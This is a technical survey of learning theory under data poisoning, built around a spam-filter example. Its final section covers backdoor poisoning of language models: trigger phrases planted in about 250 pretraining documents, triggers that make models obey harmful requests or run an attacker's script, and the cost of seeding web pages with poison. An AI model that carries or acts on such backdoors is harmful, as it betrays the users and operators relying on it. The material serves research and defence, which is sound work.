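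The obvious strategy is to predict the more common label. Suppose p = ½ and n = 10,000. The number of spam labels is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an adversary that knows the next label can almost always make the majority label wrong by changing at most 200 labels, or 2 per cent of the sample. This raises the company's error from ½ to almost 1. With a million labels, the adversary needs about 2,000 changes, or 0.2 per cent. More data makes the company more vulnerable at a given η, because random fluctuations in the number of spam labels grow only like √n, while the number of labels the adversary can change grows like n.

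No deterministic learner can escape this. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts "spam" from clean labels. If it predicts "spam" after seeing only "legitimate" labels, the adversary chooses p = 0 and the learner is always wrong. The case p = 1 is similar. Otherwise α(p) rises continuously from 0 to 1, so it equals ½ at some p, and the adversary chooses that p. Half of all samples, by probability, then lead to each prediction. By an inequality of Michel Talagrand, if a set of samples has probability ½, all but a fraction

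2e^(−b²/n)

of samples are within b changes of that set. With n = 10,000 and b = 315, the adversary can force the wrong prediction on all but about one sample in 10,000.

Deterministic learners can still guarantee an error of C·OPT plus order ηd, for a constant C. This guarantee is useful when the best rule is nearly perfect, but Hanneke and colleagues' argument implies that C must be at least 2.

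Talagrand's inequality is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that is not too small. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2017), and later Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2020), used it to amplify errors on single messages. Suppose a deterministic learner mislabels a particular message on 1 per cent of clean samples. Those samples form a set of probability 0.01, so the factor 2 in the inequality becomes 100. With n = 10,000, an adversary can raise the failure rate to at least 50 per cent with 231 changes and to at least 99 per cent with 304.

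In general, an adversary with contamination rate η can usually cause an error on any message that the learner would get wrong with probability well above e^(−η²n) after training on a clean sample. For η = 0.03 and n = 10,000, this threshold is about 0.0001. These results do not bound the share of such messages. When some rule fits all honest mail, the voting learner keeps this share to order ηd.

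### Random bits

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a randomised learner could do better in the coin game. A simple method shows that it can. The company picks 101 of its 10,000 labels at random and predicts their majority. If η = 0.01, the adversary can change 100 labels, but on average only about one of them is among the 101. With p = ½, a single change makes a correct majority wrong only when the 101 labels are split 51 to 50 in favour of the right answer, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. The adversary therefore raises the error from 0.5 to about 0.58, instead of almost to 1. The method also slightly increases the error on clean data, by at most about 0.017 for any p.

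In general, this method has an excess error of order √η, and Chornomaz and colleagues proved that no learner can do better. If a learner works well on clean data, its probability of predicting "spam" must rise from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. For η = 0.01, this range is 0.4 to 0.6, which splits into ten intervals of length 0.02. In at least one of them, the probability rises by about 0.1. The adversary sets p at the midpoint of that interval. If the next label is "spam", it changes labels until the sample looks like one with p lower by 0.01. Otherwise, it makes the sample look like one with p higher by 0.01. This adds about 0.05 to the error.

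For a class of VC dimension d, the hard case has d newsletters, each with its own p. The adversary uses its whole budget on the copies of the test message, which make up about 1/d of the sample, so its contamination rate there is about dη and the excess error is of order √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues draw the d probabilities independently, so the company learns nothing about one newsletter from the labels on the others. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes, so the bound does not depend on choosing a new distribution for each sample size.

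Training an arbitrary learner on a small random subsample may not achieve this rate, because a few changes can alter its output completely, whereas a majority vote usually has a margin. Chornomaz and colleagues instead draw a rule at random, with better rules more likely. For a finite class of m rules, the learner picks rule h with probability proportional to

e^(−t·L(h)), where t = √(ln m/η)

and L(h) is the share of the received sample that h gets wrong. If t were very large, the learner would nearly always pick the rule with the fewest mistakes, as ERM does, and a few changes could alter its choice. If t were zero, it would ignore the data.

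An adversary that changes a fraction η of the sample changes every L(h) by at most η. Each weight, and therefore the sum of the weights, changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), so the probability of choosing any rule changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). With 1,000 rules and η = 0.0001, t is about 263 and this factor is 1.054. The adversary can therefore shift the probability that the filter calls the test message spam by at most about 0.05. On average, the chosen rule's error rate on the sample is at most 0.026 higher than the best rule's.

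For an infinite class, the learner first uses a random subsample of about ½√(d/η) messages to select a finite set of representative rules, one for each way in which the class can label the subsample. With d = 10 and η = 0.0001, that is 158 messages, and the adversary has left all of them unchanged with a probability of at least about 97 per cent. The learner then applies the weighting to the representative rules and the other half of the sample. The resulting excess error is at most

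36√(ηd)·ln(e/(ηd)).

This upper bound matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, but its constant is so large that it falls below 1 only when ηd is below about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Chornomaz and colleagues show that public random bits can protect the test point as well as secret ones if the learner uses them in the right way. An adversary that knows the bits faces a deterministic learner, and it can defeat any deterministic learner, but here it has to choose the distribution before it sees the bits. The learner draws one number r, uniformly between 0 and 1, and uses it for every message. It calls a message spam if r is at most q, the probability with which the original randomised learner would have called it spam.

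Suppose q is 0.70 on the clean sample and the adversary can push it anywhere between 0.66 and 0.74. If the true label is "spam", the adversary pushes q down to 0.66, and the filter errs when r is above 0.66. This happens with probability 0.34, the same error the original learner would have made if its bits had been secret. The adversary can see from r whether its attack will work, but this gives it no better attack. The argument assumes that the test message is drawn independently of r. If an adversary could choose its message after seeing r, it could look for one with q close to r.

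The table compares the errors that learners can guarantee against untargeted and targeted adversaries, ignoring constants and the error due to a finite sample.

| Honest mail | Learner | Untargeted adversary | Targeted adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some rule fits it perfectly | any | η | dη |
| The best rule has error OPT | deterministic | OPT + η | near 1 in the worst case, even if η is only of order √(log n/n) |
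| The best rule has error OPT | randomised | OPT + η | OPT + √(dη), up to logarithms |

### Privacy as protection

The learner that weights rules by e^(−t·L(h)) is an instance of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. Its privacy parameter, which limits how much changing one record can affect the output distribution, is a = 2t/n. When ηn records change, the group privacy bound e^(aηn) equals the factor e^(2tη).

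With the numbers above and n = 100,000, a is about 0.005, which is very strong privacy. With a = 1, the bound would allow ten changed records to multiply the probability of an error by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That would protect the company only if the probability of an error on clean data were far below one in 22,000. In general, privacy gives robustness in this way only if the failure probability β on clean data is well below e^(−aηn).

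The conversion also works in the other direction. In 2023, Samuel Hopkins and co-authors gave a general method for turning robust estimators into private ones. The algorithm scores each candidate answer by how many records would have to change for the robust estimator to return it, then draws an answer with probability proportional to e^(−a·score/2). Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, which makes the algorithm private. Answers far from the truth have high scores because the estimator is robust. But the number of such answers grows exponentially with the dimension D, so their scores must be high enough to keep their total probability small.

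The private answer is therefore about as accurate as the robust estimator would be at a contamination rate of

η = (D + ln(1/β))/(an),

up to constants and logarithms. For D = 10,000, n = 4 million, a = 1 and a moderate β, this is 0.0025. Privacy then costs the company about as much accuracy as an adversary that controls 10,000 records. For normal data, where the robust error is of order η, this gives the cost of order D/(an) for private mean estimation with unlimited computing time.

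Computing the scores exactly can take exponential time, so efficient versions rely on sum-of-squares methods. Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in private Bayesian estimation, for both means and linear regression. For normally distributed measurements, they found the same overhead for regression as for means, including the additional overhead of their polynomial-time algorithm.

### Certifying that a prediction is correct

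A company may want to know whether it can trust the filter on a particular message, rather than limit the share of mail at risk. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that return a label together with a contamination rate. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to the class and the adversary has corrupted at most that share of the sample. A learner can also decline to give any guarantee.

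The best such learner needs only two ERM calculations per message. Suppose that, on a sample of 1,000 messages, the best rule that labels an invoice spam makes 12 mistakes, and the best rule that labels it legitimate makes 61. The true rule makes at most one mistake per corrupted message, so if the adversary corrupted at most 60 messages, the true rule cannot label the invoice legitimate. The learner therefore returns "spam", which is guaranteed to be correct if at most 6 per cent of the sample is corrupted. If the two rules make the same number of mistakes, the learner declines to classify the invoice. To find the best rule that gives the invoice a particular label, the company can add 1,001 copies of the invoice with that label to the sample and run ERM.

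An adversary that stays within the guaranteed rate can never cause a wrong prediction, but it can weaken the guarantee for a message it targets. Balcan and colleagues determined exactly which messages are safe from this. At contamination rate η, a message is safe if and only if every rule that disagrees with the true rule on at most a 2η fraction of the clean sample gives it the same label as the true rule. If one of these rules labeled the message differently, the adversary could relabel half of the training messages on which that rule and the true rule disagree. The sample would then fit both rules equally well, and no learner could give a correct guarantee for the message.

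For linear classifiers through the origin and inputs uniform on a ball, the share of mail outside this safe region is at most

π√D·(2η + ε).

With D = 9, η = 0.01 and a sample large enough for ε = 0.001, the learner can guarantee its predictions on more than 80 per cent of mail, whatever the adversary does. With D = 10,000, the bound guarantees nothing unless η is below about 0.0016. Even so, the share of mail without a guarantee grows only like √D, whereas the worst-case error over all distributions grows like D.

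ERM is computationally hard for linear classifiers, so Balcan and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time method for malicious noise and log-concave inputs. It first runs a version of the localisation algorithm, which finds a vector w whose angle θ to the true vector w\* is of order η. The two classifiers can disagree on a message x only when |w·x| is at most about θ|x|, so the company can certify any message for which |w·x| is larger. Since |x| is typically about √D, the uncertified band again contains a share of messages of order η√D, up to logarithms.

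These guarantees become useless if the class is very flexible. If one rule that fits the whole sample calls the invoice spam and another calls it legitimate, the learner must decline to label it, and in a class that contains every possible rule this happens for every message not in the sample. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this by adding a measure of complexity. Given a limit b on the number of messages the adversary added, its learner returns a label and two complexity levels. The label is correct if the limit holds and the true rule's complexity is below the higher level. The lower level is the complexity of a rule that gives this label and makes at most b mistakes on the sample.

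Suppose the company uses only the length of a message, allows any rule, and measures complexity by the number of times the label switches as length increases. In its sample, 50 messages shorter than 10 lines are legitimate, and 50 messages between 10 and 20 lines are spam, 25 of them shorter than 15 lines. The test message has 15 lines. If b = 5, a rule with one switch labels it spam, and any rule that labels it legitimate needs at least three switches. The learner returns "spam" with levels 1 and 3, so the label is correct if the true rule has fewer than three switches. If b = 30, a rule with one switch just above 15 lines is also possible, because it makes only 25 mistakes. Both levels are then 1, and the learner declines.

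Finding the higher level generally requires solving a new optimisation problem for every test message, which is impractical if training is slow. Blum and Saless avoid most of this work for some complexity measures. For the number of switches, dynamic programming from both ends of the sample computes most of the answer in advance. In another case, they use an algorithm that quickly updates a maximum matching in a graph after a few nodes change. Neither method extends to an arbitrary class. The guarantee also depends on the company's assumptions about b and the complexity of the true rule, and the company cannot verify those assumptions from the corrupted sample.

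## What harm can correctly labelled poison do?

A sample usually fits many classifiers. An adversary that adds only true examples can still change which of them the learner picks.

A support vector machine returns the linear boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest message on either side. Suppose each message has two measurements, x and y, and is spam when x is above 5. In the company's sample, legitimate messages have x up to 4, spam messages have x from 6 upwards, and y ranges from 0 to 10 in both groups. The machine returns the correct boundary, the vertical line x = 5. The adversary then adds a legitimate message at x = 4.9, y = 10 and a spam message at x = 5.1, y = 0. Both labels are true, but the boundary tilts and now runs from x = 4.55 at y = 0 to x = 5.45 at y = 10. The new filter lets through a fake invoice at x = 5.2, y = 10, although it is spam.

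The filter's average error hardly changes, because little honest mail has x between 4 and 6. In general, if some rule in the class labels all mail correctly, correctly labelled poison can cause errors on particular messages but cannot raise ERM's average error much. A rule that fits the poisoned sample also fits the n honest messages in it, so its average error is still of order d/n, up to logarithms.

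### The attackable rate

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, measure this harm by the attackable rate, the share of honest mail that an adversary could get mislabelled if it chose its poison separately for each message. The adversary knows the sample, the true rule and the target message. It may add any number of correctly labelled messages but cannot change or remove honest ones.

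Two learners that both fit the sample perfectly can have very different attackable rates. Suppose the filter uses one measurement between 0 and 1 and calls a message spam if it falls in some interval. All honest mail is legitimate, and the company has 1,000 messages spread at random over the range. A learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the spam in its sample labels everything legitimate, and adding correctly labelled messages doesn't change this, so its attackable rate is zero. A learner that returns the longest interval that fits the sample marks the widest gap between neighbouring messages as spam. Its error is the width of that gap, usually less than 1 per cent of the range. But the adversary can add legitimate messages to all the other gaps until the target's gap is the widest. It can do this for every target outside the sample, so the attackable rate is 100 per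 cent.

The shortest-interval learner calls a message spam only if every rule that fits the sample calls it spam. The same method works for any class in which the overlap of two rules is also a rule, such as lists of conditions that must all hold. Adding correctly labelled examples can then only correct the filter's mistakes, so the attackable rate equals the ordinary error. A sample of order d/ε is enough for a rate of ε.

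Blum and colleagues also proved that any deterministic learner whose attackable rate is guaranteed to shrink to zero must have an ordinary error of order 1/n. Many ERM learners exceed this error by a factor of log n. An ordinary error of order 1/n does not guarantee a low attackable rate, since the support vector machine is an optimal PAC learner for linear classifiers but has a high attackable rate.

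### Linear classifiers

With two or more measurements, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate for linear classifiers, however large the sample. In the proof for three measurements, all messages lie on a sphere, which a linear classifier divides along a circle. Messages on or inside the circle are spam, and those outside are legitimate. All honest messages lie on the circle. To attack one of them, the adversary draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at that message, and adds as many legitimate messages along it as there are honest messages.

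The company sees two touching circles, one all spam and the other all legitimate. The honest mail could lie on either circle, with a different linear classifier as the true rule in each case, and the company cannot tell which. The two classifiers disagree about the target, which lies where the circles touch, so in one of the two cases the filter mislabels it with probability at least ½.

This attack works only if some honest mail lies on the boundary. Suppose that messages have length at most 1 and that a strip of width γ around the boundary contains no honest mail. The company can then divide the space into cells so small that no cell containing honest mail crosses the boundary, and give each message the label of any example in its cell. Correctly labelled additions cannot mislead this filter, but the company needs honest examples in nearly every cell where honest mail is likely to fall,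 and the number of cells grows like (2/γ)ᴰ. For γ = 1/8 and D = 10, (2/γ)ᴰ is about 10¹².

Some exponential growth is unavoidable. Blum and colleagues show that, for γ = 1/8 and D above 256, every learner needs at least

e^((D−1)/128)/(192ε)

messages for an attackable rate of ε. With ε = 0.01, this is only about 1,300 for D = 1,000, but more than 10³³ for D = 10,000. The adversary in this proof adds mirror images of all the training messages, reflected in a hyperplane that depends on the target. In two dimensions, by contrast, a binary search over the direction of the boundary needs a sample that grows only slightly faster than log(1/γ). True examples can make the search go deeper but cannot divert it.

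For the support vector machine, a bound of the same form holds even if the adversary adds only one message. In high dimensions, random messages are nearly perpendicular, so the honest spam in the proof is at least 1.3 away from a typical spam target. The adversary places one legitimate message just across the true boundary, within 0.25 of the target. The machine then classifies the target as legitimate, like its nearest neighbour.

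### Limited numbers of planted messages

Blum and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable if the adversary can add at most t messages. They use the same split-and-vote method that protects against targeted attacks with arbitrary changes. With 10t+1 blocks, a sample of order dt/ε, up to logarithmic factors, gives an attackable rate of ε.

The growth with t is necessary for some classes. Blum and colleagues use on the order of d separate spheres, each with its own circle of honest mail. Each circle is so rare that it contributes only about t/8 messages to the sample, so the adversary has enough poison to imitate any one of them.

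The voting learner works even when the planted labels are false. Requiring true labels therefore weakens an adversary with a limited budget by at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case, although it can matter for particular classes. Blum and colleagues also conjecture that an unlimited adversary is essentially no stronger than one that adds as many messages as there are honest ones, because none of their impossibility proofs requires more than that.

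### Replacing messages at random

An adversary may also replace honest messages instead of only adding to them. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) analyses p-tampering, in which the adversary gains control of each training message independently with probability η (the paper's p). The adversary may replace a message it controls with any other correctly labelled message, so p-tampering is malicious noise restricted to correct labels.

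Suppose a deterministic learner mislabels the target with probability μ after training on a clean sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an attack that raises this probability to about

μ/(1 − η(1−μ)).

With η = 0.1, the attack raises the learner's probability of error on the target from 10 to 11 per cent when μ = 0.1, and from 1 to 1.11 per cent when μ = 0.01. The attack multiplies this probability by at most 1/(1−η), so it is a serious threat only if the learner was already unreliable on the target or the adversary controls much of the sample.

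Each time the adversary gets control, it draws a candidate message from honest mail. It estimates how likely the learner is to mislabel the target if the sample contains this candidate, by completing the sample at random many times and training the learner on each version. If the candidate makes the mistake likely, the adversary keeps it with high probability. If it doesn't keep a candidate, it draws another. Every sample that leads to the mistake becomes 1/(1−η+ημ) times as likely as it would be without the adversary. This takes polynomial time, but the adversary has to train the learner many times for each message it replaces.

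A weaker adversary, which can only discard an honest message and accept whichever one comes next, does almost as well, raising the 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

If the adversary can instead choose which messages to replace, it can make failure almost certain by replacing on the order of √n of them, up to logarithmic factors. This follows from the amplification argument from concentration of measure. Blum and colleagues point out that these replacements can all be correctly labelled too.

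The same distinction matters for the average error. Under p-tampering, the roughly (1−η)n messages that the adversary did not control remain a fair sample, and any rule that fits the whole sample also fits them. Learning therefore succeeds for any η below 1, though with η = 0.9 the company needs about ten times as much data. If the adversary could also choose the labels, controlling half of the sample would be enough to make the data useless.

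Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that learning can fail if the adversary sees each message before deciding whether to replace it. Suppose η = 0.1 and mail consists of 20 equally common newsletters. The adversary can replace every copy of one newsletter, about 5 per cent of the sample, with correctly labelled copies of another, so no label in the sample is false. The company then has to guess the missing newsletter's label, and if it guesses wrong, its error is 5 per cent, however large the sample.

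### Filters that may abstain

So far, the filter has had to label every message, but *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) lets it abstain, for example by passing a message to a human reviewer. T messages arrive one at a time. Some are independent draws from honest mail, and the adversary inserts the others, as many as it likes. After the filter answers "spam" or "legitimate" or abstains, it is given the message's true label, but it is never told whether the message was honest. Every wrong answer counts against the filter, as does every abstention on an honest message.

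The adversary has to decide whether to insert a message before it sees the honest one that would otherwise arrive, so unlike Blum and colleagues' adversary, it cannot tailor its poison to a particular honest message. Its natural targets are the messages it inserts itself, such as the fake invoice.

Suppose a message is spam when its one measurement exceeds an unknown threshold. Against any filter that must always answer, the adversary can pick the threshold at random and keep sending messages from the middle of the range where the threshold could still be. Each answer then has an even chance of being wrong, so the filter makes about 500 mistakes in 1,000 messages, and the total keeps growing as the adversary sends more. A filter that abstains whenever the rules that fit the past labels disagree never makes a mistake, however many messages the adversary inserts. By symmetry, the i-th honest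 message falls in the uncertain range with probability at most about 2/i, so this filter abstains on at most about 2 ln T of T honest messages, or 14 of 1,000.

This cautious filter fails for richer classes of rules. If spam may be any interval and all honest mail is legitimate, some rule always marks only the new message as spam, so the filter abstains on every message it has not seen before. A useful filter must sometimes classify a message when it might be wrong, and learn from its mistakes.

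Goel and colleagues give such a filter for the case where the company knows the honest distribution:

1. Start with k = d, and keep track of the rules that fit every label so far.
2. Compute the probability that these rules could label k fresh honest messages in every possible way.
3. When a message arrives, compute the same probability twice more, once assuming that the message is spam and once assuming that it is legitimate.
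4. If both results are at least 60 per cent of the original probability, abstain. Otherwise, answer with the label that gives the higher result.
5. Once the probability falls to T⁻ᵏ, reduce k by 1.

Each mistake cuts the probability by at least 40 per cent, so the filter can make only about 2k ln T mistakes for each k, or d² ln T in total. It also rarely abstains on honest messages. If both labels preserve 60 per cent of the groups of k messages that the rules could label in every way, at least a fifth of those groups survive both labels. Adding the new message to any of these gives a group of k+1 that the rules can label in every way. Such larger groups were already very rare when the filter moved down to k, so it abstains on at most 6d honest messages on average.

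*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the first bound to order d log T by summing the probabilities for all k, with weight Tᵏ, instead of handling them one at a time. The sum starts at no more than (1+T)ᵈ and never falls below 1, and each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. The filter abstains on at most two honest messages on average.

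If the company does not know the honest distribution, it must infer what honest mail looks like from a history that may be mostly planted. Goel and colleagues handled only classes of VC dimension 1 and axis-aligned rectangles. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) found a method for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. They also proved that, for any α between 0 and 1, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which any filter must either make about T^α mistakes or abstain on about T^(1−α) honest messages. Blanchard and colleagues then achieved T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions, up to constants, and showed that no filter can do better for some classes. The table gives the bounds for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, omitting constants and logarithms in the last two rows.

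| Honest distribution | Bound | Mistakes | Abstentions on honest mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Goel and colleagues | d² ln T (1,400) | 6d (60) |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | d ln(1+T)/ln(4/3) (480) | 2 |
| Unknown, insertions fixed in advance | Yu and Blanchard | T^(3/4) (32,000) | d²T^(3/4) (more than T) |
| Unknown, insertions fixed in advance | Blanchard and colleagues | √(dT) (3,200) | √(dT) (3,200) |

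If the adversary can react to the filter and the honest distribution is unknown, the known guarantees require extra structure in the class. Linear classifiers have this structure, but their bounds include a factor of D⁵log⁵T, so they are too large to be useful for a million messages even when D = 2. Yu and Blanchard left open whether comparable guarantees are possible for every class of finite VC dimension.

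These bounds do not count abstentions on planted messages, so an adversary that inserts a million messages could make the filters send nearly all of them to human review without affecting the bounds. The filters also require every label to be correct. Each label permanently rules out the classifiers that disagree with it, so a single false label can eliminate the correct classifier.

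## How much of this theory carries over to large neural networks?

Companies train language models on text from the public web, much of which strangers can edit. Such training violates most of the assumptions behind the theorems.

The theorems assume that honest data are independent draws from the distribution on which the company will later measure error. A language model learns first from web pages (pretraining), then from a much smaller set of curated conversations and tasks (post-training), and then receives requests that may resemble neither. Some robust learners also need a trusted reference sample. The curated set cannot serve as one, even if the company trusts it, because it isn't a clean sample of web text. Web text also does not follow a normal, log-concave or any other known distribution.

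The theorems also need a limited class of rules. The VC dimension d of a neural network is usually at least on the order of its number of parameters. A common recipe uses about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens, or a few hundred million documents. The number of documents n is then far smaller than d, so a bound of order d/n exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee. Larger models have the same problem, because the recipe increases the data only in proportion to the parameters.

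### A fraction or a number of documents

Most of the theorems assume that the adversary controls a fixed fraction η of the sample, so the number of documents it controls grows with the sample. Someone who plants text on the web may instead be able to plant only a fixed number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They used three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document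 contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the generated text, meaning how improbable the text was. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 at every size. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

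The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

The theorems would not rule out this backdoor even if their assumptions held. With η = 0.0000016, the bound of 2η permits about three errors per million ordinary predictions. But clean text never contains the trigger, so the model's behaviour after the trigger adds nothing to the average error. Among inputs that contain the trigger, the contamination rate is 100 per cent, however large the corpus is. The bounds on targeted errors do not rule out the backdoor either, because they apply to test points drawn from honest data.

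Two later papers suggest that the number of poisoned documents is not all that matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer Michael in German, and found that the fraction of poisoned examples also matters when their number is near the minimum needed. With 100,000 clean examples and 128 examples per training step, Qwen3-8B learned to do this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500, adding clean examples weakened the effect once a training step contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent with up to 400,000 clean examples, even though a step contained only 0.48 poisoned examples on average at 400,000.

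Concentrating poisoned examples too heavily can also make an attack less efficient. Souly and colleagues needed more of them when they put many into the same training step, and suggested that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

The required number also seems to depend on what the model has to learn. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught the models to run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens left a backdoor that survived clean post-training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger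 was a rare string.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison for the rare string to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish. Success fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent in the one training run they compared. Because the corpus stayed the same size, the number and fraction of poisoned documents fell together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. For the file path, success at a fixed fraction rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent at 4 billion.

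Getting a fixed number of poisoned documents into a training corpus may also take more effort than it seems. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of reaching the corpus. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

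### A theory of triggers

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a trigger attack can succeed. In their model, a trigger is a change to a message that leaves its true label the same, such as an added invisible character. The adversary draws spam messages, adds the trigger, labels them legitimate and plants them in the training data, and the learner then trains a filter by ERM. The attack succeeds if the filter lets through nearly all spam with the trigger, no matter how many clean messages the learner has.

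Whether a trigger can succeed depends on the memorisation capacity of the problem. This is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs such that, however one labels the k sets, the class contains a rule that gives them those labels and agrees with the true rule on honest mail with probability 1. Manoj and Blum proved that a successful trigger exists if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce. A capacity of k allows k different triggers at once.

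Suppose a linear filter uses 10,000 features, and 50 of them never appear in honest mail. The weights on those 50 features don't affect how the filter classifies honest mail, so the capacity is at least 50. The adversary plants spam that contains one of these features and is labelled legitimate, and the filter can fit these examples by giving that feature a large weight. If honest mail instead fills a convex region of the feature space, any linear classifier through the origin that classifies honest mail correctly is also correct throughout the region, so the capacity is zero.

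Even when the data fill the input space, a rule can sometimes mislabel particular inputs without raising its average error. Suppose the filter uses only a message's length, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label switches once as length increases. If the class allows 11 switches, a rule can reverse the label at five exact lengths, using two switches for each. This doesn't affect average error, because the probability that a message has exactly one of those lengths is zero.

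The number of poisoned messages that is enough for an attack is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where ε is the share of triggered spam that the filter may still catch, and δ is the probability that the attack fails. The number of clean messages does not appear, so the theorem fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that dilution barely matters. It does not explain the number 250. For a network with 13 billion parameters, the formula gives more than 13 billion documents. The formula is an upper limit for any rule in the class and any ERM learner, and training by gradient descent evidently learns a fixed phrase from far less.

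Manoj and Blum also showed that a learner can defend itself if it knows the family of possible triggers and can minimise the robust loss, which is the share of the sample that a classifier gets wrong when someone applies the worst permitted trigger to each message. Triggers do not change true labels, so the true rule has a robust loss of zero on honest messages. If 100 of 10,000 messages are poisoned, the true rule makes at most 100 robust mistakes on the sample, and so does the classifier with the lowest robust loss. A trigger can therefore mislead that classifier on at most 100 of the 9,900 honest messages, or about 1 per cent. If the lowest robust loss is high, the learner rejects the sample as corrupted.

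When the loss also counts triggered inputs, a small fraction of poison again does little harm. But nobody has a list of all possible triggers for a language model, and the file paths that Hu and colleagues used look harmless. Minimising this robust loss can also be computationally intractable. Filtering out the poison instead does not avoid the problem. Manoj and Blum proved that, when the poisoned fraction is small enough, filtering is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists triggers. Gradient-based filters have limits of their own in large networks.

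Later theory concerns the strength of the trigger. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single planted point can be enough to create a backdoor if the adversary makes it long enough. For a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, the point lies in a random direction, and its length must be about nτR when n is large, where R is the greatest length of an honest message and τ is a bound on the cosine of the angle between the planted point and any honest message. With D = 10,000 and n = 1,000, τ is about 0.045, so the point must be about 45 times as long as the longest honest message. With a million messages, it must be about 57,000 times as long. Such a point should be easy to spot, though Peinemann and colleagues do not study detection. They also found that much shorter points worked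 on real datasets.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They fixed the poisoned fraction and the strength of the trigger at test time, and varied its strength α in training. For the squared loss, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is approximately

Aα/(B + Cα²),

where A, B and C do not depend on α. This rises to a peak and then falls, because the classifier can fit a very strong trigger with a small weight. The adversary of Peinemann and colleagues avoids the fall by making the trigger at test time very strong as well. Flynn and colleagues also found that the most damaging direction is the one in which honest data vary least, which resembles the unused features in Manoj and Blum's theory. Their experiments with an image network, ResNet-18, showed the same patterns with 5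 per cent of the data poisoned.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) addresses the difference between the fraction and the number of poisoned examples. In its model, clean and poisoned examples reach each coordinate at random, at rates proportional to 1−η and η. When poison is sparse, most coordinates receive no poisoned examples and a few receive one. The effect of poison then scales differently than when every coordinate averages over many examples.

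### Generating valid text from a contaminated stream

Language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, is a better model of a system that writes text than classification or estimation. A language is an infinite set of strings, and the learner knows a list of possible languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An adversary picks one of them, K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each string of K eventually appears. After each string, the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to K.

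Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can succeed for every countable collection, meaning any collection that can be written as a list. It does not have to identify K, which is impossible for many collections. In a later version of the algorithm, the learner sees n strings, takes the first n languages on the list, and drops those that lack a string it has seen. It then goes down the remaining list for as long as the languages it has included share infinitely many strings, and outputs one of these shared strings. Eventually, the learner has dropped every language listed before K that lacks some string of K. The languages left before K all contain K, so they share infinitely many strings with it, and the learner includes K. From then on, all its outputs belong to K.

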